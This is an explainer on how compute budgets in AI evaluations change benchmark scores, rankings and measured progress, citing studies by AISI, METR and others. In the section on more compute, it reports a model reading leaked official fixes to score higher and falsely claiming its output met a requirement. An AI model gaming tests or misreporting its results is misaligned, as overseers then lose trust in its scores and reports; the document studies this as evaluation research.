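# Comparing AI capability and safety test results obtained with different compute budgets

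## What is an evaluation budget, and why can it make two scores incomparable?

An AI system's score on a test depends partly on how much computing the tester lets it use. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, handles text in units called tokens, each a short word or part of one, and every token it reads or writes takes time and money. Testers therefore limit how much a system may use on one task, and this limit is called the evaluation budget. It can be set in tokens, tries, hours or dollars, and the same model may fail a task under a small budget and solve it under a larger one. When two published scores come from different budgets, a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the systems differ or only the budgets do.

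### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that testers can give to different systems. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, using benchmarks or other methods. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science of AI risk, defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had a nearly identical definition without those three words, which matter here because the budget is one of the conditions.

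A safety evaluation tests whether a system could cause harm. Some safety evaluations test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer network. These are capability evaluations, but their results inform a different decision. Others measure behaviour, such as how often a model complies with a harmful request. In red-teaming, testers attack the system to find ways around its safeguards. Standards bodies tend to treat these kinds of testing separately. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left red-teaming out of its best-practice document and referred readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise describes automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as a common instrument that cannot meet every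 evaluation objective. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and businesses use them to judge whether it can take over a task.

A model by itself only produces text. For any task longer than a question and an answer, the tester puts it inside a harness (often called a scaffold), software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and ends the run. The harness sends the model the task and the record of the work so far. The model returns some reasoning and a request, such as to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. One pass through this loop is a turn. The run ends when the model submits an answer or when it reaches a limit, and a program, a person or another model then grades the result. Running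 into a limit usually counts as a failure, just as a wrong answer does.

A benchmark score is typically the share of tasks solved. Some testers convert it into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Both measures depend on the model, the harness, the set of tasks and the budget. The effects of these are hard to separate, as *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) showed with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line. At the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in OpenAI's own Codex harness than in a general-purpose one called Terminus-2. With more time, Terminus-2 made up most of the gap, so Codex's advantage was mostly speed.

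### Training compute and inference compute

Developers use training compute before anyone tests the finished model, so testers can't control it. The evaluation budget limits only inference compute, also called test-time compute, which the finished model uses while it works on a task. Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites earlier work suggesting that ten times the inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times the compute in pre-training, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most data. According to the essay, the benefit is likely to be largest on tasks that have checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, and on those that take people a long time.

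This relation became widely known on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against training compute and against test-time compute. In both plots, the points rose in close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) pointed out that such a line is less impressive than it looks, because each further equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor again, and that the compute axis had no numbers. OpenAI also gave o1's AIME results in a table, as 74.4% with one sample per problem and 83.3% by majority vote among 64. Tables like this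 remained the usual format. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, objected that many evaluations still report performance at a single restrictive budget.

### Where a tester sets the budget

Most runs have several limits in force at once, and the one that stops the run need not be the one in the headline.

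Two parts of an evaluation budget, reasoning effort and the cap on tokens per call, apply to a single call to the model. Reasoning effort is a setting, such as "high", that controls how much reasoning text the model writes before it answers. The cap sets a fixed limit on that text. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and, separately, between 5 million and 30 million tokens for a whole run, depending on the benchmark. Reading 16,000 tokens as the whole budget would understate it by a factor of at least 300.

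The cap on total tokens covers everything the model reads and writes during a run. The total grows quickly because the harness resends the record of earlier work at every turn. If a run lasts 200 turns and the record averages 50,000 tokens, the model reads 10 million tokens, although it may write only a small fraction of that.

A tester can also cap turns or wall-clock time, meaning elapsed time on an ordinary clock. Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair jobs, allow up to 250 turns; those of Terminal-Bench allow up to 3.3 hours. A time limit is simple to state, but it does not press equally on every system. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit-layout tasks, the time limit stopped the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash in 51 of 120 attempts and never stopped OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both worked under the same rule, and for one of them the rule was hardly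 a limit at all. (Which unit makes for a fair match is a separate and harder question.)

Spending limits convert tokens to money at each model's price. Models can then be compared by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $10 per success. A model that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds three times in four costs $8 per success, so it is cheaper for anyone who needs the task done.

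Context compaction is easy to overlook because it does not look like a limit. A model can take in only a certain amount of text in one call, called its context window, and a long run eventually fills it. Compaction replaces the earlier turns with a summary so that the run can continue. Otherwise, the run may have to end with much of its token budget unused. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. Compaction also changes how much testing a given sum buys. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which introduces one such method, reports that three runs of Kimi K2.6 through all of Terminal-Bench cost $91.65 without it and $58.01 with it. At those prices, $60 would pay for three runs with compaction but only one without.

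The budget also includes the number of attempts. The success rate at k attempts is the share of cases in which at least one of k tries succeeds. If a single try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, this rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a task 20% of the time with one try will solve it about 67% of the time with five, without any change to the model. OpenAI's o1 announcement gives an example. A version of o1 trained further for programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems with 50 submissions per problem, which the system selected from a larger pool of candidates. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without needing a selection method. A model may also make several submissions within a single run, revising its answer after learning that it was wrong, so a report that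 mentions "attempts" should specify whether it means separate tries or submissions within one run.

An evaluator can use a large budget serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, across several shorter independent attempts. A long attempt gives the system room to explore and repair its mistakes, while several shorter ones raise the chance that at least one works. A system given ten million tokens may therefore score differently on one run of ten million than on ten runs of one million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two approaches for four agent systems at totals from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Longer runs kept producing better solutions, but the gain from each further multiplication of the token count eventually shrank, until starting a fresh session improved results more than extending the old one.

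### Two models and two budgets

An invented example shows what all this does to a comparison. Model A solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens per task and 50% with 100 million. Model B solves 20% and 60%. A reader who sees one published score for each model could be looking at any of these pairs:

| A's budget | B's budget | A's score | B's score | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
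| 1 million | 1 million | 30% | 20% | A leads by 10 points |
| 100 million | 100 million | 50% | 60% | B leads by 10 points |
| 100 million | 1 million | 50% | 20% | A leads by 30 points |
| 1 million | 100 million | 30% | 60% | B leads by 30 points |

So the reader may conclude that A is somewhat better, that B is somewhat better, or that whichever model had the larger budget is far better. A 30-point lead appears only when the models get different budgets. A matched budget, meaning the same limit in a stated unit for every system compared, prevents that error. It does not settle which model is better overall, because A does better at 1 million tokens and B does better at 100 million.

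An inference scaling curve, which plots score against inference compute, shows this. If both curves are straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis, A gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens and B gains 20. The curves cross at 10 million tokens, where each model solves 40%, so a tester who chose that budget would report a tie.

The same mismatch as in the rows above appeared in a much-shared chart after OpenAI's o3 followed o1. The chart showed o3 at 76% to 88% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and o1 at 25% to 32%. Forethought observed that nobody had tested the two at the same cost. Compared with o1 at its low-compute setting, o3 used over ten times as much inference compute at its low setting and over a thousand times as much at its high setting. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for that benchmark. Forethought guessed that o3 did improve on o1 at equal cost, but the chart was weak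 evidence for it.

The 60% in the example is also a lower bound on what B can do, because B's curve was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes this point in general terms. The score is a lower bound because of how testers build the curve. For each run, McFadyen and colleagues record the token count κ at which the system first reaches its best score. On a task with a right and a wrong answer, the score at budget t is the share of runs that succeed with κ ≤ t, so raising t can add successes but never remove them. A run that would have succeeded at 120 million tokens counts as a failure at 100 million, and the single score doesn't distinguish it from a run that would have failed at any budget.

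The argument depends on giving credit for any correct submission during a run. When the same researchers counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. If only the final answer counts, a longer run can do worse, so evaluators need to check whether a small-budget score is a lower bound.

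Testers also need a rule for deciding that a curve has stopped rising. The flat part is its plateau, and McFadyen and colleagues look for it by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a gain below 1 point as weak remaining growth. On the straight-line assumption above, g at 100 million tokens is 10 for A and 20 for B, so neither is near a plateau, and B's lead would widen if the lines continued. The lines must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%, but two measured points per model are too few to show where.

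A curve can flatten before the model reaches its best performance. The plateau may depend on elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Scores may rise again with a harness that manages memory better or lets the model check its work. The plateau may also come from a second limit that the plot doesn't show. If a cap of 50 turns ends every run by 3 million tokens, the curve will be flat from there to 100 million, regardless of what the model could have done with the remaining tokens.

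## How much does one model's score change with its budget?

On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, a tenfold larger budget raised the average score of six leading models by about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times larger raised the average score by 0.3 points. Both figures come from the June 2026 AISI study, in which McFadyen and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks with token caps well above the usual ones.

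### How AISI measured it

The main experiment covered three successive models from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. These models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. The researchers ran each model on five benchmarks: FrontierMath; HealthBench; Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test software work; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. They left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model with many tries could get them right by guessing.

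The cap per run was 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three. The study also used earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different set of models. One test, capped at 50 million tokens, is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the system must break some piece of software or encryption to find a hidden string. The other, capped at 100 million, is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network.

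Each model attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs on the five main benchmarks. All runs used one simple harness with context compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one it was prompted to refine the answer or try something quite different. In the no-feedback condition, the harness replied only that the answer had been saved. In the oracle feedback condition, the harness reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. A separate model stopped a run after three consecutive submissions that meant the same thing.

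From these runs the researchers built inference scaling curves by the rule described in the previous section. In symbols, the curve for a single run i is

S_i(t) = s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

Here t is a token budget and s_i is the run's final score, which is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 if none was. (On HealthBench, it is the score of the best submission.) κ_i is again the token count at which the run first reached that score. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The curve for a whole benchmark is the mean over all N runs:

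S(t) = (1/N) · Σ S_i(t)

If three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 9 million tokens, the curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. One set of runs gives a score for every budget below the cap, which saves a lot of money. But the score at 1 million tokens comes from runs that had 10 million available. A model given a 1-million limit from the start might use its tokens differently and score higher.

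### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To see what testers normally miss, McFadyen and colleagues first estimated the budgets testers normally set. Published evaluations state their limits in different units, so the researchers converted them to tokens. Where a leaderboard limits time or turns, they took the median number of tokens, across models, that their own runs had used by that point. The table uses the upper end of each resulting range as the starting budget. Its last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

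| Benchmark | Usual budget, upper end (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

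Terminal-Bench looks nearly flat in the fourth column but steep in the last. The study's cap was only 37% above the largest usual budget, which left little room for a gain to show in the fourth column. The slope at the cap, called g in the previous section, also indicates that Terminal-Bench scores were still rising. Growth counts as weak when g is below 1 point. All six models were above that threshold on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were above it on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

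The averages also hide large differences between models. The spread across models is about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the average gains. The FrontierMath result is the least reliable of the five, because the study used only twelve problems, all public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

AISI reported much larger gains in a summary published around the start of July 2026. Performance on the two software benchmarks improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. One million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range for Terminal-Bench and not far above the bottom for SWE-Bench Pro, whereas the gains in the table start from the top of the range. Most of the improvement therefore falls between the smallest and largest budgets used in published evaluations. A tester who stops at 1 million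 tokens misses much of it, but allowing 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro is enough to capture almost all of it.

The units probably differ as well. AISI reports an improvement of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam from 1 million to 5 million tokens. If this figure comes from the same runs as the 11.9-point gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, it can't mean 22 points, because these curves never fall and so the gain over part of the range can't exceed the gain over all of it. A relative gain of 22% would fit. The six models averaged 41.7% at the cap of 5 million tokens, so they would have scored about 34% at 1 million, which is 7 or 8 points lower.

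### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

AISI had seen the effect earlier in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran part of its private test suite on models from before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

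Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a test capped at 10 million, those tasks would have appeared to be beyond the models' abilities. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less than newer ones did.

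Individual runs were cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's averages went from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The expense comes from repetition. At AISI's average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500 for one model. (The same post plots cost per success against budget. It falls and then rises again, as runs that have already gone wrong use up more tokens.)

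AISI states three limits on the result. All the tasks were cyber tasks. The two organisations could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model, although comparing models in the same type of harness suggests that the model matters. They made enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate any particular success rate precisely.

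AISI later found a pattern that may explain why the rise is smooth. Across its own cyber tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. Each increase in budget therefore lets the agent complete some longer tasks, which also raises the time horizon that a tester would estimate. Token needs vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two domains.

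### Do benchmarks stop too early?

Some researchers at METR suspect that the problem goes well beyond the benchmarks above. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a June 2026 post, Joel Becker argues that many published scores would rise if the AI could do an "adequate" amount of work. He defines this as using tokens until performance plateaus or, for readers who care about cost, until the AI has cost more than a person would for the same job.

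His best evidence is METR's own RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. The team expected scores to level off quickly as the models of the time, such as o1-preview, made more attempts, but when they collected more data, scores kept rising. Scores within a single long attempt did typically level off. But agents on RE-Bench can usually see their score as they work, so a harness could get the same gain within one long run by making short attempts in sequence and keeping the best one.

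The other examples compare agents with people. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, the human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Becker notes that in WeirdML an agent spends at most a few dollars on a task that would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars. He expects recent models to do much better with comparable spending, but nobody had tested them with the larger budgets he describes.

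PostTrainBench shows that a higher cap may not be enough to raise a score. Its agents get ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a language model by further training, and several stopped after two to four hours. Longer runs tended to get better results. A twenty-hour cap would not help an agent that quits after three hours, so the tester would have to get it to keep working, which is a matter of elicitation. Becker also concedes that METR does not know where the benefits of more tokens end. Large software projects that divide into parts seem well suited to larger token budgets, as do experiments where an agent can try many options that each take few resources.

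### How much depends on being told the answer is wrong?

In the AISI study, part of the gain came from letting models submit more than once. McFadyen and colleagues compared each run's first submission with the best result it reached later:

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback (points) | Gain with correctness feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
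|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Correctness feedback, which tells the model that its last answer was wrong, inflates the score most on Humanity's Last Exam, by nearly 16 points. On the other four benchmarks the difference is 2 to 4 points, and among these the effect on whether runs eventually succeeded was statistically significant only for SWE-Bench Pro. Raising budgets beyond the usual levels added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and 8.3 without it. On each of the other benchmarks, the gains with and without feedback differed by less than a point.

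The no-feedback figures also overstate what a user would get, because they credit a run if any of its submissions was correct. A user who receives a dozen different answers and cannot check them does not know which to use. If only the first submission counted, the no-feedback gain in the table would be zero by definition. If only the last counted, SWE-Bench Pro scores would not fall as described above for HealthBench, because models on SWE-Bench Pro tend to reach the correct answer and stay with it. In a small pilot, using a second model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

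How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A programmer with a good test suite or a mathematician with a proof-checking program has something close to correctness feedback, but a patient asking about symptoms has no comparable way to check the model's answers.

AISI concludes that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in code, cyber and mathematics, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This may explain why some benchmarks respond to compute and others do not. An agent that runs its code and sees an error can use the next million tokens to fix it. Writing medical advice gives the agent no such signal, so it may use further tokens to reword a good answer or make it worse.

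The study's own results fit this only loosely. SWE-Bench Pro is among the most checkable benchmarks, yet its curve was almost flat beyond 16 million tokens. Nearly all the unsolved runs there ended because the model kept resubmitting the same answer rather than running out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam the models had no tools and, in one condition, no feedback, yet they gained 8 points. HealthBench may be flat because the models lack the medical knowledge or because the harness doesn't suit the task. McFadyen and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot determine which is correct.

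### One long run or ten short ones

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the maximum budget with ten independent runs at a tenth of that budget each. They counted a task as solved by the ten runs if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
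| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

The last three benchmarks involve long tasks that use tools. A run has to get some way into the task before it can succeed, so one run that is long enough achieves more than ten that are too short. The first two benchmarks need only a written answer, so starting over loses little progress.

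The HealthBench figure is probably too high because of grading errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, graded the answers, and its grades differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. An answer counted as a success in this comparison if it scored above 0.38. Taking the best of ten selects the luckiest grade, so even unbiased errors of this size should raise the figure. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. This matters little on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check.

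Parallel runs helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

Splitting a token budget among a few sessions can be better than spending it on one long session or many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* compared agents' progress with the improvement from repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result. If every attempt draws its score from the same distribution, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, this is a lead of 400 · log₁₀(n/m). Fresh attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task. The point where an agent's gains within a session drop below this rate suggests how long the session should be. On one shape-packing puzzle,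 this suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions. The three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

### What newer models do with the extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from one model generation to the next into reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two of the model's runs solve it. Reliability is the share of runs that solve such a task, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

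Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which added the capture-the-flag tasks to the main five. From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on capture-the-flag, 25 on Terminal-Bench and only 3 or 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved everywhere except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter of the tokens on capture-the-flag tasks, half on HealthBench and four-fifths on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also mentions that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

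AISI also says that newer models gain more from extra compute, but the evidence is mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds that scaling curves have shifted upwards over time and that the largest useful budget has grown, but it finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. The AISI paper is also more qualified than the summary. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models had steeper curves once they had begun to succeed. On the other three benchmarks, this pattern was weak or absent. The claim seems to hold for some kinds of hard task, but it hasn't yet been shown to hold generally.

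### When more compute does nothing, or harm

Since S(t) cannot fall, a larger budget can lower the measured score only when testers count the final answer or run the model separately at different settings, usually different levels of reasoning effort.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons of models from 2025 and earlier. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models and looked at individual tasks. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved.

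An eight-to-five split could easily arise by chance, and each task had only one run per setting. When the researchers ran each task four times on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. So these results do not establish that more effort makes a model worse at a given task, but they do show that more effort does not guarantee a better result. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

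Stronger evidence of harm comes from shorter problems, where researchers can follow an answer as the reasoning lengthens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. It also reports that wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning behind them, but hard questions lead to both long reasoning and mistakes, so this correlation alone doesn't show that length causes errors. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking how the answer to a single problem changes. It found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that is merely wordy from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Only the second kind lowers a score, and trimming wasted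 tokens doesn't necessarily prevent it.

Higher effort can also raise a score by making a model more likely to find answers that are already available. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the code history could contain the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest level they tested. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at that highest level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent gain from extra compute came from finding answers more often.

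A score that stays flat as compute increases may reflect the test more than the effect of compute. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels on two software tasks. Its score on one task was 29 out of 31, which seemed to leave room for improvement, but the researchers traced the two missing points to faults in their own checking program. The model therefore had full marks at every level, and more compute could not have raised its score. On open-ended work, the effect of compute can depend on what is measured. In the statistical modelling tasks of *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), more effort clearly increased token use but improved only some of the quality scores. The effect can also be large. In the harder of two conditions on *ScrambleToolBench*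 (2026), a test of how agents use tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort, although each setting had only 20 episodes.

Because tasks vary this much, Sun and colleagues propose starting every task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, this raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. The comparison somewhat favours the proposal, because it allows a second attempt where fixed high effort allows one. The method also needs an outside check of whether an attempt succeeded, and their examples show why the model can't provide it. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's check, while the low-effort run passed.

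## Do rankings and measured rates of progress change with the budget?

A larger budget can change which of two models ranks higher, as it did for the invented models A and B, but it often changes only the size of the lead. The effect on measured progress is easier to find. AISI's estimated rate of improvement on cyber tasks is about 60% higher at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

### Four small models at seven token limits

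In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested directly whether rankings change with the budget, though on small models. They gave four open-weight models 2,017 questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, multiple choice). Each model answered every question under seven output limits, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens. A response that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as wrong.

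The table shows the leader at four of the limits, with its score and its lead in points over the runner-up. An asterisk marks a lead small enough to be due to chance.

| Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% (13.8) | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% (7.8) | Llama 3 8B, 7.1% (2.6*) |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% (2.6*) | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% (19.4) | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% (7.6) |
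| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% (12.1) | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% (15.1) | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% (13.1) |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% (3.2) | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% (3.7*) | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% (1.0*) |

The leader changes on all three benchmarks. According to the paper's abstract, the reversal is statistically significant on each (p < 0.01), but the paper's tests support this only for GSM8K. A convincing reversal needs one model with a clear lead at one token limit and a different model with a clear lead at another. On MATH-500, only Llama 3.3 70B has a clear lead at any limit. On GPQA-Diamond, the 8B model's lead at 512 tokens has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence for one of a dozen comparisons.

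The low limits also favour models that write briefly. A limit of 256 tokens is less than 200 words. Qwen 3 32B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, hit the limit on 59.7% of the GPQA questions even at 4,096 tokens, against 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. To control for this, Guedes de Souza and Panisson repeated the comparison using only the questions that all four models had finished. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B kept its lead on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, but Qwen moved into first place on MATH-500. Too few questions remain to run the same check at the small limits, where the other models lead. Llama's lead on GSM8K at 256 tokens may therefore only reflect its shorter answers. That is an advantage for an app with a hard limit on output, but it is weak evidence about which model reasons better.

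The paper's other main finding is that accuracy on a question can fall as the token limit rises. Depending on the model and benchmark, this happened on 3.6% to 25.8% of questions, and on 3% to 19% after the researchers excluded truncated responses. They call it overthinking, but inconsistent output from the services running the models is a simpler explanation and fits the set-up better. The limit is a software setting that cuts off the output, and the prompts did not mention it. The researchers had also turned off random sampling, so the same question should have produced the same text every time. If a response was complete within 512 tokens, raising the limit to 1,024 should have changed nothing. A different answer suggests that the service did not reproduce its earlier output, which is common with commercial services. Llama 3 8B, which had by far the most such cases, ran on three companies'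 services.

The 3% to 19% therefore probably measures variation between runs more than harm from extra tokens. Random variation would also explain why the affected questions differ so much between models: at most 14% of them affected two or more. (The evidence for overthinking in the previous section comes from other studies, which followed answers as the reasoning lengthened.)

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also trained a program to choose the best model for each question. After training on the two mathematics benchmarks, it scored 22.9% on GPQA-Diamond across all token limits when given the limit and 24.2% when not. The budget patterns it learned from mathematics did not transfer to science, so a crossing point found on one benchmark is a poor guide to another.

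The study shows that rankings can reverse under tight limits, but it can't show how often they reverse among the agents that testers now care most about. Its largest limit is a quarter of the 16,000 reasoning tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed for a single call, and it excluded dedicated reasoning models such as o1 because the limit might not constrain their hidden reasoning.

### Rankings of current agents

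Current models respond very differently to a larger budget. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 300 tasks such as scheduling, handling documents and coordinating several online services. They ran each task three times and reported the share of tasks that each model passed every time. On the general workflow tasks, going from low to high reasoning effort raised this share by 23.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4.

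If one tester ran both models at low effort and another ran both at high effort, their estimates of the gap between the models would thus differ by about 20 points. Whether they would also rank the models differently depends on how far apart the models were at low effort. Counting only tasks passed three times out of three magnifies the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 55.9% of the general tasks by this measure at its highest effort, so its low-effort figure would be about 32%. If all tasks were equally hard, those figures would correspond to single-attempt success rates of 82% and 69%, a difference of 13 points instead of about 24.

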